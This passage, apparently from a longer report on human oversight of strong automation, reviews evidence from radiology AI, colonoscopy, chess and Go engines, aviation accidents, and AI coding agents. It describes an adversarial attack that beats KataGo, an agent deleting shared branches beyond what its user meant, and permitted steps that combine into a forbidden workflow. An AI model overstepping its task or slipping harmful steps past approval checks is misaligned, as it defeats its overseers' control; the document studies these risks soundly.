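In routine screening, radiologists would rarely see a cancer that the AI had missed. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* examined past mammograms from 1,254 women with breast cancer and found that an AI gave about 80% of them its highest risk score. In MASAI's AI group, about 8 in every 1,000 women had a cancer that doctors found at screening or in the interval afterwards. If the AI failed to give its top score to a fifth of those women, a radiologist would see one missed cancer in roughly every 600 women screened. In the NHS eye-tracking test, the AI had missed a cancer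 in nearly one mammogram in four. Misses were therefore far more common in that test than they would be in practice, but the test may understate how hard it is to stay alert for one, because hundreds of uneventful scans would give radiologists good reason to trust the AI.

A screening programme can do well for years without good checking if its AI keeps performing well, but the AI could get worse without anyone noticing. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes an editorial in which the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced readers used to a good system might overlook a change in its performance after a software update. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases.

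Sánchez describes a precedent from outside radiology, a system for predicting sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had tested it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, which made the overall pattern hard to notice.

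### Do doctors get worse without the AI?

A doctor who stops searching carefully when an AI helps her may also search less well without it. The only direct evidence of this Sánchez found comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. The task resembles reading a scan, and AI can help by marking possible growths on the screen.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system, looking only at colonoscopies the doctors performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the system was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after. The drop remained after statistical adjustment for other differences between the procedures.

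The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so they can't be sure that AI caused the change. Sánchez points out that the patients may have differed between the two periods, or that detection may have varied with the season or been falling already. The doctors may also have chosen to use AI for the patients they thought most likely to have adenomas, which would leave fewer to find in the other patients.

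Even if AI was responsible, three months is a short time for people with this much experience to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for a mark on the screen, and still have been able to search properly when they tried. The study doesn't show how long the drop lasted, or whether radiologists would have a similar one.

AI also improved detection while doctors were using it. In one randomised trial that Sánchez reports, it raised the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%, and in another from 20.3% to 29.1%. A hospital that always has the AI available might accept a 6-point drop in doctors' detection rate without it in exchange for gains of this size. But the drop would still matter for oversight when the AI is running, because a doctor who finds fewer adenomas by herself will probably also find fewer of those that the AI misses.

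### Who gets the blame?

Radiologists may also follow an AI they don't believe. Two of the nine readers in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up anything the program marked, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm, because of the possible legal consequences. Another said the doctors who had requested a scan were unsettled to hear about a mark, so radiologists had to justify disagreeing with it.

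When the AI marks an image, it leaves a record that a lawyer could later use against a radiologist who dismissed the mark. If she orders another scan instead, the patient bears most of the burden of a false alarm. Fear of a lawsuit could therefore lead radiologists to order tests that do the patient more harm than good. Sánchez thinks this is plausible but says nobody has tested it.

According to Sánchez, a doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following a wrong AI recommendation, or for disregarding available information after rejecting a right one. Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol in the medical journal *BMJ*. It reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's health service, has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor. Sokol advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and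 to have a better reason for accepting one than that the AI made it.

### Reading without a radiologist

If a radiologist adds little to a good AI, a hospital might let the AI read some images alone. In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists and an AI examined the same mammograms. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the radiologists couldn't see the AI's results, and that mammograms with a high enough AI score went to a consensus conference even if no radiologist had selected them. AuntMinnie reports that the AI alone performed about as well as two radiologists. Screening would have found 246 cancers if only the AI had selected mammograms for the conference, compared with 250 if two radiologists had. People still discussed the cases the AI selected, so this comparison covers only the initial reading.

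Some AI systems already screen images without a specialist checking their results. Sánchez describes a trial in which one examined eye photographs of 900 people with diabetes. It detected 87.2% of cases of diabetic eye damage and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without it. *Beyond autonomy* (2026) reports that ChestLink, a system approved in Europe, detects 99.9% of abnormalities in chest X-ray screening, but the paper argues that medicine needs AI teammates rather than AI doctors.

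In the Norwegian breast screening study, 54% of examinations had the lowest risk scores, 1 to 5. If radiologists had not read these mammograms, they would have missed 15 of the 949 cancers they found at screening and avoided 219 of their 568 false alarms. Cancers were far more common in the sample than in ordinary screening, so the number missed per 1,000 women would be much lower in practice.

Those 15 cancers show what radiologists can add on mammograms that an AI scores as low-risk. But the radiologists found them without seeing any AI score. They might have found fewer if they had known the scores were low.

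## What happened in chess once engines were plainly stronger than people?

The computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and today's chess programs, called engines, are far stronger than any human. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) uses chess as a model for fields where AI outperforms the best experts but people remain involved, perhaps because the transition is slow, they enjoy the work, or regulations require human oversight.

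Chess players have had about twenty years to find out what a person can add to a stronger engine. At first people seemed to add a good deal, but it is now hard to show that they add anything at the highest level.

### Amateurs with three computers

Between 2005 and 2008, players competed in eight "freestyle" tournaments that allowed any help, including computers, books and grandmasters. Some entered as "centaurs", teams in which a person and an engine analysed the game together and the person chose the moves. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) reports that centaurs consistently finished first, even though engines were already stronger than people.

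The people in these teams did not have to be good at chess. In June 2005, with four entrants left in one tournament, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) tentatively concluded that a grandmaster with a computer was the strongest chess player in the world. Four days later, ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) announced that two American amateurs with three computers had won. The amateurs were rated 1685 and 1398, while grandmasters are usually rated about 2500 or higher.

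Kasparov discussed their win in *The Chess Master and the Computer*. In a passage quoted in Los Thunderlads' *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess*, he credited their skill at "coaching" their computers to look very deeply into positions. He concluded that weak players with a machine and a better process had beaten strong players with a machine and a worse process. Other centaur players also said it was important to know what their engine did well and badly.

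But computing power mattered too. Nickel reports in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* that an engine running on 32 processors outperformed the experienced human freestylers in the qualifying stage of the sixth tournament. None of the grandmasters scored the 5.5 points out of 8 that they needed in practice to qualify. Entrants used different engines and hardware, so the results can't show how much of a centaur's success was due to the person.

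### Good moves that nobody can pick out

Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated centaurs. The "human" was Maia, a program that had learned from human games to play like a strong amateur. Its partner was Leela, an engine that had learned only by playing against itself. The team played any move they agreed on, and when they disagreed, a "manager" chose between their moves. Each team played 1,000 games against another engine, scoring 1 point for a win and half a point for a draw.

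| Maia and Leela at similar strength | Average points per game |
|---|---|
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Team with a strong chess engine as manager | 0.48 to 0.50 |
| Team with a manager trained to recognise which partner to trust | 0.54 |
| Team with an "oracle" that simulated how the game would continue | 0.80 |

The trained manager received only the position on the board, not the moves that Maia and Leela recommended. It still did better at this job than the chess engine, which would have scored 0.94 at its strongest setting if it had played the games itself. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that the engine's skill worked against it because it judged each move as if an expert would play the rest of the game, when Maia and Leela would. Knowledge of the partners was more useful here than knowledge of chess, which may help explain how two amateurs could beat grandmasters.

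The researchers then replaced Leela with stronger and stronger versions and left Maia unchanged. Both managers still got better results from the team than Leela got alone with the first new version, but not with the stronger ones. The oracle still improved on Leela by choosing Maia's move on rare occasions. So Maia could still help in a few important positions, but no realistic manager could tell which ones.

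The oracle's results probably overstate the possible gain. Because the oracle had access to the opponent's future replies, almost any second suggestion might have improved its results. Even so, the simulation fits the override formula, under which a reviewer must overrule an AI more selectively as it improves.

### World championships without a winner

Correspondence players can spend days on a move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use engines. Each player is therefore a human in the loop, with complete authority over an engine that plays better than they do. As a result, almost all games in recent world championship finals have been draws.

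| World final | Games | Results |
|---|---|---|
| 32nd, ended October 2022 | 136 | 119 draws, 17 wins |
| 33rd, November 2022 to August 2025 | 136 | 126 draws, 10 wins |
| 34th, began December 2024 | 105 | 54% finished by August 2026, all draws |

Even the few wins are weak evidence of chess skill. In the 32nd final, 13 of the 17 wins were against the player who finished last. The federation's own *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) attributes all ten wins in the 33rd final to the sudden death of one player, the former world champion A. S. Dronov. The ten players who had drawn all their other games shared the title.

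Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, says that around 98% of games in many correspondence tournaments end in draws. He helped organise a trial of a new scoring system that distinguishes between kinds of draw, for example by giving more points to a player who finishes with more material on the board.

People still want to play. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026) records that entries for the championship as a whole are stable, and that entries for the preliminary round rose by almost 23% in a year. But the federation couldn't find 17 qualified players willing to play in the 34th final, and started it with 15.

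### Edwards's case for the human

Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd final, argues in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (2023) that people still mattered. He writes that the best correspondence players don't let their computers choose the moves, because engines are weak at long-term planning and often rate many moves as equally good.

His best example is a 2017 game against the Russian correspondence champion, Evgeny Lobanov. On move 12, Edwards moved a bishop to a square where it seemed he would lose a piece. Engines rejected the move even after days of analysis. But when Edwards started an engine from a position four moves later, just after a bishop sacrifice, its evaluation showed that he was winning. He had written a book about that type of sacrifice, so he knew which position to have the engine examine. This let him check his idea without having to out-calculate the engine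 or overrule it on faith.

Edwards used a similar approach against Sergey Osipov in the world final. He followed a plan that he says the engine could not find or assess, and during one long stretch he ran his computers for five days or more on each move. The game ended in a draw after 119 moves. The Spectator Australia reports that Edwards spent thousands of hours trying to win it.

Edwards sounds much less confident in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). He says that one of his two wins in the final came from a clerical error, and that "everything has changed" since engines began to use neural networks. He thinks the main remaining hope for humans may be the kind of slow manoeuvring he tried against Osipov. The clearest evidence that human input helps therefore comes from games against earlier engines.

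The draws alone don't prove that people have become useless. If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, two players who each improved on their engines would also draw. To measure what people add, someone would have to enter an engine with no human help. Edwards challenges anyone who thinks they could draw at this level with an engine on a laptop to prove it. In *ELO rating*, a forum thread on the chess site Lichess, an anonymous user suggests almost the same experiment, with three minutes of engine time per move, but doesn't know anyone willing to do it.

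The same user points to an ICCF qualifier game in which a player lost by making a blunder that even a weak engine immediately identifies. An anonymous post is poor evidence of how often this happens.

Edwards also shows that someone can accept that a machine is stronger and still check it closely. He calls engines magnificent at calculating tactics, yet he tests their suggestions for days at a time. But his advice to aspiring correspondence grandmasters includes retiring from their jobs, and few overseers could give checking that much time.

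### Being shown the move or told to look

How an engine helps can affect whether people keep thinking for themselves. *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, by Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, describes an experiment from their 2025 paper, *Action vs. attention signals for human-AI collaboration*. About 300 players from 55 countries, including 36 with official master titles, played full games of chess. In some games, an AI showed them the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it told them that the moment was critical but didn't suggest a move. In the rest, they had no help.

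Players who saw the best move usually played it, and quickly. On the moves that followed, they took longer and made more mistakes. Players who got only the alert slowed down and thought harder. Their next move improved less than that of players who saw the best move, but they also played better afterwards. Both kinds of help led to better results than no help.

The AI's advice was extremely accurate, so the mistakes that followed came from deferring to correct advice. Poulidis and colleagues think following the advice interrupted the players' own train of thought and reduced their effort. The INSEAD Knowledge version of the article quotes a player who admitted, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals".

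Laziness may not be the whole explanation. An engine's best move is often best only if the player finds the right moves after it. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) points out that people may fail to find them, so recommending the best move can make their overall performance worse. A player who followed the AI into a position they didn't understand would also slow down and make mistakes, even if they were trying hard. The strong engine in the centaur simulation had the same problem when it chose moves for weaker partners.

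Alerting expert players that a position was important gave them over 70% of the benefit of being shown the move. Weaker players gained less from the alert, since knowing that a position is important doesn't help much if you can't work out what to do. An alert might therefore be a good compromise for an overseer who is competent but weaker than the machine, because it directs her attention but lets her make her own judgement.

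But the system has to identify which moments are critical. DocBot could alert the doctor when its confidence in a diagnosis was low, but not when its confidence was high and the diagnosis was wrong. She might then take the lack of an alert as a sign that the case was safe.

### When a stronger player disagrees

Chess players don't always defer to a stronger player. In *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025) asked 102 tournament players in Lebanon to judge which side was ahead in 20 positions, and by how much. The players chose from four possible answers, saw an adviser's answers and could then change their own. For ten positions the adviser was an International Master rated 2335, higher than any participant, and for the other ten it was a casual player.

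Some participants knew which adviser they had. When the master disagreed with them, 47% of the weaker half of these players and 53% of the stronger half kept their original answer. When the casual player disagreed, around 80% of answers stayed the same, so these players did take the adviser's ability into account, but they gave the master's ability far too little weight.

Participants would have done better to copy the master, who was right 75% of the time. The master's advice raised the share of correct answers only from 33% to 43% in the weaker half and from 41% to 51% in the stronger half, counting participants who didn't know who was advising them. By not following the advice more often, they lowered their expected earnings, because one randomly chosen answer was worth $10 if it was correct.

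Players are unlikely to have kept their answers out of ignorance of their own level, since ratings make chess players unusually aware of how good they are. Bouacida and colleagues suggest overconfidence or a wish to stay in control, but players who said in a questionnaire that they liked being in control were no more likely to keep their answers. Having already worked out an answer may also have made players reluctant to give it up.

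The adviser was human because a comparison with computer advice would have been difficult. Chess players have long treated engine analysis as the gold standard, and the researchers used it to decide which answers were correct. If an engine had disagreed with the participants, many more of them would probably have changed their answers.

So the result may apply to a system like the chest X-ray AI that radiologists gave too little weight, but not to machines whose superiority everyone takes for granted. The X-ray AI was more like the master than a modern chess engine, because it was better than most of the people it advised but often wrong, and its users hadn't spent decades losing to it. People don't automatically defer to an adviser they know is better, at least while the adviser still makes mistakes and they have an answer of their own.

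### Blind spots in Go

The board game Go shows that a machine can be far better than people on average and still make mistakes an amateur would avoid. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go engines. It won more than 97% of its games when KataGo was playing at a superhuman setting.

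It did this without playing good Go, most effectively by letting KataGo form a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo didn't recognise the danger until it was too late to save the stones. People could also learn the method. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, used it to beat KataGo repeatedly without a computer's help during the games.

The weakness has been hard to remove. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training the engine on examples of the trap, training it against a series of new attackers, and changing the design of its neural network. Some defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same trap.

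This is encouraging for a weaker judge, up to a point. Someone who knows about the trap can be right to overrule a Go engine that would beat them in any normal game. But they would be unlikely to discover the trap by watching normal games, because the dangerous positions rarely come up. The researchers found it by running a program against KataGo many times with the sole aim of making it lose. Similarly, an organisation may learn more about its AI's weaknesses from people who deliberately try to break it than from reviewers who approve its everyday decisions.

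### What chess leaves out

Chess players agree on what counts as success, so once an engine has proved stronger, there is little left to argue about. In medicine, however, a better prediction doesn't settle which treatment to choose. DocBot might predict better than any doctor how long a patient will live with each treatment, but the patient could reasonably give up three months of life to avoid severe side effects.

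A chess player also has no information about the position that the engine lacks, so chess has no equivalent of Meehl's broken leg. The shrinking human role in chess is therefore a poor guide to what people can add where they still have information that the machine lacks. An ordinary engine has no reason to mislead the player either, although researchers have studied games with deceptive advisers.

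A chess player who trusts an engine too much harms only their own result, so nobody else needs a way to appeal, whereas a doctor's misplaced trust in AI harms the patient.

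## What did aviation learn about pilots who trust their automation?

Airline pilots have supervised capable automation for decades. An autopilot steers the aircraft, a flight management computer guides it along the route, and a warning system monitors the engines and recommends a response when something fails. Pilots usually fly by hand only during take-off and landing. For the rest of the flight they are on the loop, watching the automation and taking over if it goes wrong.

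### An engine fire that wasn't there

Research on automation bias began with pilots in the 1990s. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots who were used to highly computerised cockpits. During a simulated flight, the warning system reported an engine fire that didn't exist. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway.

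Some pilots then justified the decision by saying they remembered several other indicators of a fire, although none had been present. Mosier (2009) calls this "phantom memory" in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*. A reviewer who honestly says she checked an AI's answer may therefore be wrong about what she saw.

The pilots may have been acting partly out of caution, since ignoring a real fire is usually worse than shutting down a healthy engine. Aviation Today suggests they may also have doubted themselves. A pilot who hasn't followed events closely may assume he has missed something, not that the computer is wrong.

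*Automation*, a report to NASA, describes how Skitka measured the effect of automation more precisely, using students rather than airline pilots. The 80 students steered a simulated aircraft while watching a map and a set of gauges. Half had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions on another 6.

| Average number of correct responses | Without the aid | With the aid |
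|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| 6 events that the aid failed to announce | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| 6 events on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| All 100 events | 83.7 | 88.7 |

Students without the aid could not make an error on the last 6 events, because they had no wrong instruction to follow. Overall the aid was worth having, but it led students who had it to miss events they would almost always have noticed without it.

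These students did not overrate the aid. They knew it could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right. On average, they guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Yet they followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions.

The students' opinions of the aid did seem to matter somewhat. Those who agreed more strongly that it made them more accurate, or that it let them off-load responsibility, made more errors of both kinds, though they gave these opinions only after the flights. Skitka writes that the students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but the accompanying table suggests the opposite, that students made fewer errors the more mistakes they thought the aid made.

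People in the simulator who followed wrong instructions may have disbelieved the gauges, or they may not have looked at them. Skitka gave another 70 students a written scenario in which a computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. The students knew how reliable each source was, and they generally chose the more reliable one, with no overall preference for the computer. This suggests that people in the simulator followed wrong instructions because they hadn't checked the gauges. But the students with the written scenario had nothing else to do, so they could easily weigh both sources.

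### A second pilot, a reminder and a sense of responsibility

Airliners have two pilots, so one might catch what the other misses. In another of Skitka's experiments, 48 students flew alone and 48 pairs flew as crews. The co-pilot in each pair also solved multiplication problems, to imitate a co-pilot's other duties. The pairs made about as many errors as the students who flew alone. Related research with professional pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews, but did not compare them with solo pilots.

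Reminders did not help either. Skitka told some students that they must verify every instruction, and added the word "Verify" to the instructions that some of them saw. Neither step detectably reduced errors. Teaching students about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of 6, but they still missed as many of the events that the automation failed to announce.

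Mosier and colleagues also tried making pilots accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. However, pilots who reported feeling more accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. That feeling may have made them careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to have it. An airline can't create it just by announcing that pilots are accountable.

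### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why a good machine might leave its supervisor with a harder job. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. A designer who considers people unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator to do whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate.

The operator then loses practice. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and people find it harder to recall knowledge that they rarely need. After years of monitoring, a formerly experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one when she has to take over.

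When she takes over, something has probably gone wrong, so she needs more skill than usual. She also has to catch up on what the process has been doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act within seconds can't do that.

Citing earlier experiments, Bainbridge argues that even highly motivated people can't monitor something attentively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can replace the human monitor, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

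Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators so rarely have to intervene. She also worried that the first generation of operators to monitor these systems was relying on skills learned in years of manual work, and that later generations would never acquire those skills.

Operators can lose their skills without believing that the machine is better than they are. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. Those operators apparently preferred to control the process themselves, but they would still have lost their skills if management had always prevented them from doing so. A high opinion of automation could speed up that loss by making people less inclined to practise or to follow what the system is doing.

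### Which skills fade

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested this theory on 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots, who averaged about 17,800 flight hours, flew with different amounts of automation, and the researchers secretly introduced instrument failures.

The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, even though only two at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the steering-command display switched off. They had much more trouble keeping track of the flight. When they had to navigate without the flight management computer, only one avoided a significant error. Three descended below the minimum altitude for the approach.

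They also noticed failures more reliably than they dealt with them. When one altimeter gave false readings, all 16 said something was wrong, but only 11 compared it with the others in the cockpit. The other five all strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed indicator was wrong, 15 of the 16 slowed down until they set off the stall warning, which signals that the wings are about to lose lift. Half of the pilots set it off at least four times.

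The skills that had declined most were knowing what should happen next and working out which instrument to believe, both of which a supervisor needs. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots had got out of the habit of following what the computer was doing.

The experiment had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, so it can't show how much automation was to blame. The researchers also switched off the automatic failure alerts and told the co-pilot not to help, so a real crew might do better. Still, the results fit Bainbridge's theory, and the drop in detection among Polish colonoscopy doctors raises a similar worry in medicine.

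### Air France 447 and the return to hand flying

A real crew had already faced false airspeed readings. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected while the captain was resting, so two co-pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, at night. According to the final report of France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, the pilot at the controls raised the nose until the aircraft stalled, and the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

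The probes had recovered within about a minute. But the BEA found that the co-pilots had not been trained in manual handling or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. They had working controls and the authority to fly the aircraft, but had to figure out what was happening with almost no warning.

Too much trust in automation doesn't fully explain the accident. The stall warning was automated and correct, and the crew did not respond to it effectively even when it sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The warning was also badly designed for such an extreme situation. It stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the data. Lowering the nose was the right response, but it could start the warning again and so seem to make things worse.

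The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) now requires airline pilots to train for manual flight without reliable airspeed, among other exercises listed in its *Flightpath Management* (2022). The document also recommends, without requiring it, that airlines encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, and potentially entire flights, when conditions allow. The FAA warns that rules requiring too much use of automation may erode manual skills.

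The FAA also recommends surprising pilots in training, because a familiar exercise may not reveal how skilled they are. Casner and colleagues had found that pilots who said they at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument failures handled them no better than the rest, a weakness that surprise addresses. Pilots who know an exercise in advance may learn its answer but little about diagnosis.

### The 737 MAX

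Practice would have been less help to the pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft had an automatic function called MCAS, which lowered the nose when a sensor indicated it was too high. It used only one sensor at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, false sensor readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

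Indonesia's transport safety committee reported in 2019 that Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and training. The Lion Air captain countered it more than 20 times without identifying the cause. A different crew had experienced the same fault in the same aircraft the day before. That crew, which had a third pilot in the cockpit, switched off the electric motor that MCAS used and flew on safely.

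The Ethiopian Airlines crew had information about MCAS that Boeing and regulators had issued after the first crash. They used the cut-off switches to disconnect the motor that MCAS controlled, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the backup wheel by hand. Flight data indicate that they then restored power to the motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Boeing had assumed pilots would quickly recognise the problem and use an existing procedure. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in September 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alarms a failed sensor could set off. So the company had relied on pilots as a safeguard without testing whether they could recognise and handle the problem in realistic conditions.

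These pilots fought the machine rather than surrendering their judgement to it out of admiration. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the Lion Air crew lacked epistemic access, and the Ethiopian crew lost much of their causal power once they could no longer turn the wheel. Before the FAA let the aircraft fly again, it required simulator training and made Boeing change MCAS to compare two sensors and limit its force so that pilots could always overcome it.

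### When the safest choice is to obey

Aviation learned a different lesson on 1 July 2002, when a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend when a collision is likely.

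According to a 2004 report by Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, an air traffic controller noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev crew to descend. Seconds later, the Tupolev crew received a TCAS command to climb, and the Boeing crew received one to descend. The Boeing crew followed the TCAS command. The Tupolev crew discussed the contradiction but kept following the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided.

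The Tupolev crew had some reason to act as they did. The BFU found that the international and national rules on TCAS, and the instructions from manufacturers and airlines, were inconsistent and incomplete. The crew's own operations manual gave air traffic control the leading role in avoiding collisions. They received two conflicting instructions less than a minute before the collision and had no clear rule about which to follow.

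The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets global aviation standards, made the rule explicit in 2003. Pilots must immediately follow a TCAS instruction to climb or descend, even if a controller tells them otherwise, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a pilot reports such an instruction, the controller must stop directing that aircraft's movements until the conflict is over.

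This rule makes sense even if TCAS is not a better judge than a controller in general. The two crews need to do different things, and TCAS coordinates its instructions between the aircraft so that they do. Descending would have saved the Tupolev if the Boeing had climbed. A pilot who overrides TCAS can make the other crew's correct response fatal. The controller at Überlingen couldn't coordinate with TCAS because he did not know what it had told either crew.

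This is close to the "pre-emption" view of authority, on which the authority's verdict replaces your own reasons. But the pre-emption covers only one kind of decision. TCAS doesn't choose the route or decide whether to land, and pilots may disregard it if obeying would endanger the aircraft, for example by causing a stall. The captain keeps final authority over the flight, but has a standing duty not to substitute her own guess for TCAS's instruction about which way to go to avoid a collision.

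Airlines have good reasons to trust TCAS with this decision. Engineers tested its logic on very large numbers of simulated encounters, and regulators certified it for this purpose. Pilots practise following its instructions in simulators, so an emergency isn't the first time they have to decide whether to trust it. MCAS also moved an aircraft up or down in response to sensor data, but its designers had not adequately tested what would happen when the sensor failed, and many pilots flying with it didn't know it existed.

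Incident reports help regulators improve both the automation and the rules for using it. TCAS could fail to reverse its instructions when one crew flew the wrong way, as the Tupolev's crew did. European regulators made compulsory a later version that was better at recognising this and telling the other crew to change direction. In its guidance, the FAA also tells airlines to revise their procedures using flight data, voluntary safety reports and cockpit observations. Pilots can obey TCAS without auditing it in the half-minute before a possible collision because other people examine its performance over thousands of flights.

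A hospital could copy part of this arrangement by requiring doctors to follow DocBot's warnings about dangerous drug combinations, if it had tested that function thoroughly and tracked its errors. But that evidence would not justify making doctors follow DocBot's diagnoses, just as trust in TCAS does not justify letting it choose where to land.

### One pilot, and AI in the cockpit

Manufacturers and regulators have considered whether better automation could replace one of the two pilots. In 2022 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asked ICAO to prepare for airliners with smaller crews. AVweb's *Europe Urges Automation, FAA Stresses Stick And Rudder* contrasted this with FAA guidance on hand flying published the same week.

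EASA has since become more cautious. It had been studying two arrangements: one pilot at the controls during quieter parts of the flight while the other rests, and one pilot for the whole flight. *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reports that the agency moved its decision from 2027 to 2030. In June 2025, AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-pilot Operations Research* (2025) reported that EASA would need new research and technology before it could recommend single-pilot operations. EASA concluded that the evidence could not sufficiently demonstrate that, with current cockpits, even the first arrangement was as safe as having two pilots at the controls. This doesn't prove that the arrangement would be less safe, but aviation regulators expect anyone proposing a change to show that it is safe enough.

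IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, opposes smaller crews. In a paper to ICAO's Assembly, it argued that automation can support two pilots but can't make up for the absence of one. The risks it listed were workload, fatigue, security and the only pilot becoming incapacitated. Pilots have jobs to protect, but EASA's research identified many of the same risks.

Skitka found that pairs made as many automation errors as individuals, which weakens the claim that two people will necessarily check a machine better than one. The experiment did not test other reasons for having a second pilot, who can share the work in an emergency or land the aircraft if the first falls ill.

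Regulators are taking a similarly gradual approach to AI. EASA's 2024 guidance distinguishes AI that assists a person, AI that teams with a person, and more autonomous systems. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for trustworthy AI in aviation. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety advises developers not to treat AI as a person and to leave responsibility with the people who design and use it.

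The FAA also distinguishes AI that stays fixed after training from AI that keeps learning in use. A regulator can test a fixed system before it flies and hold later copies to the same standard. If a system keeps changing, its past performance is weaker evidence of what it will do next, so a rule that pilots must obey it would be much harder to justify.

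## Do people still check when AI agents ask for approval?

Pilots supervise systems that engineers have tested for particular jobs, but an AI agent can take on almost any task a user types in, and its supervisor is usually that user. The agent plans the task and carries it out with tools that edit files, run commands or open web pages. Before some steps, it stops and asks for permission, and the user has to judge the step while trying to get her own work done.

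Most of the evidence comes from programming, where agents are most common. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on a program. The agent searched the shared server for branches with matching names and tried to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on her own computer. A permission request lets her prevent this only if she reads the command and notices that it would delete the shared copies.

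### Why a single step is hard to judge

An agent's user has much more to review than a radiologist who checks one finding at a time with the image in front of her. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, each user message set off about ten actions and about 2,400 words of output, and some set off over 100 actions. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI write that the volume of AI-written code quickly exceeds what people can thoroughly oversee.

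Even a user who reads every request may not have the information she needs to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that this information may lie outside the requested action. For example, publishing a folder might be harmless unless the agent copied a customer list into it 20 steps earlier.

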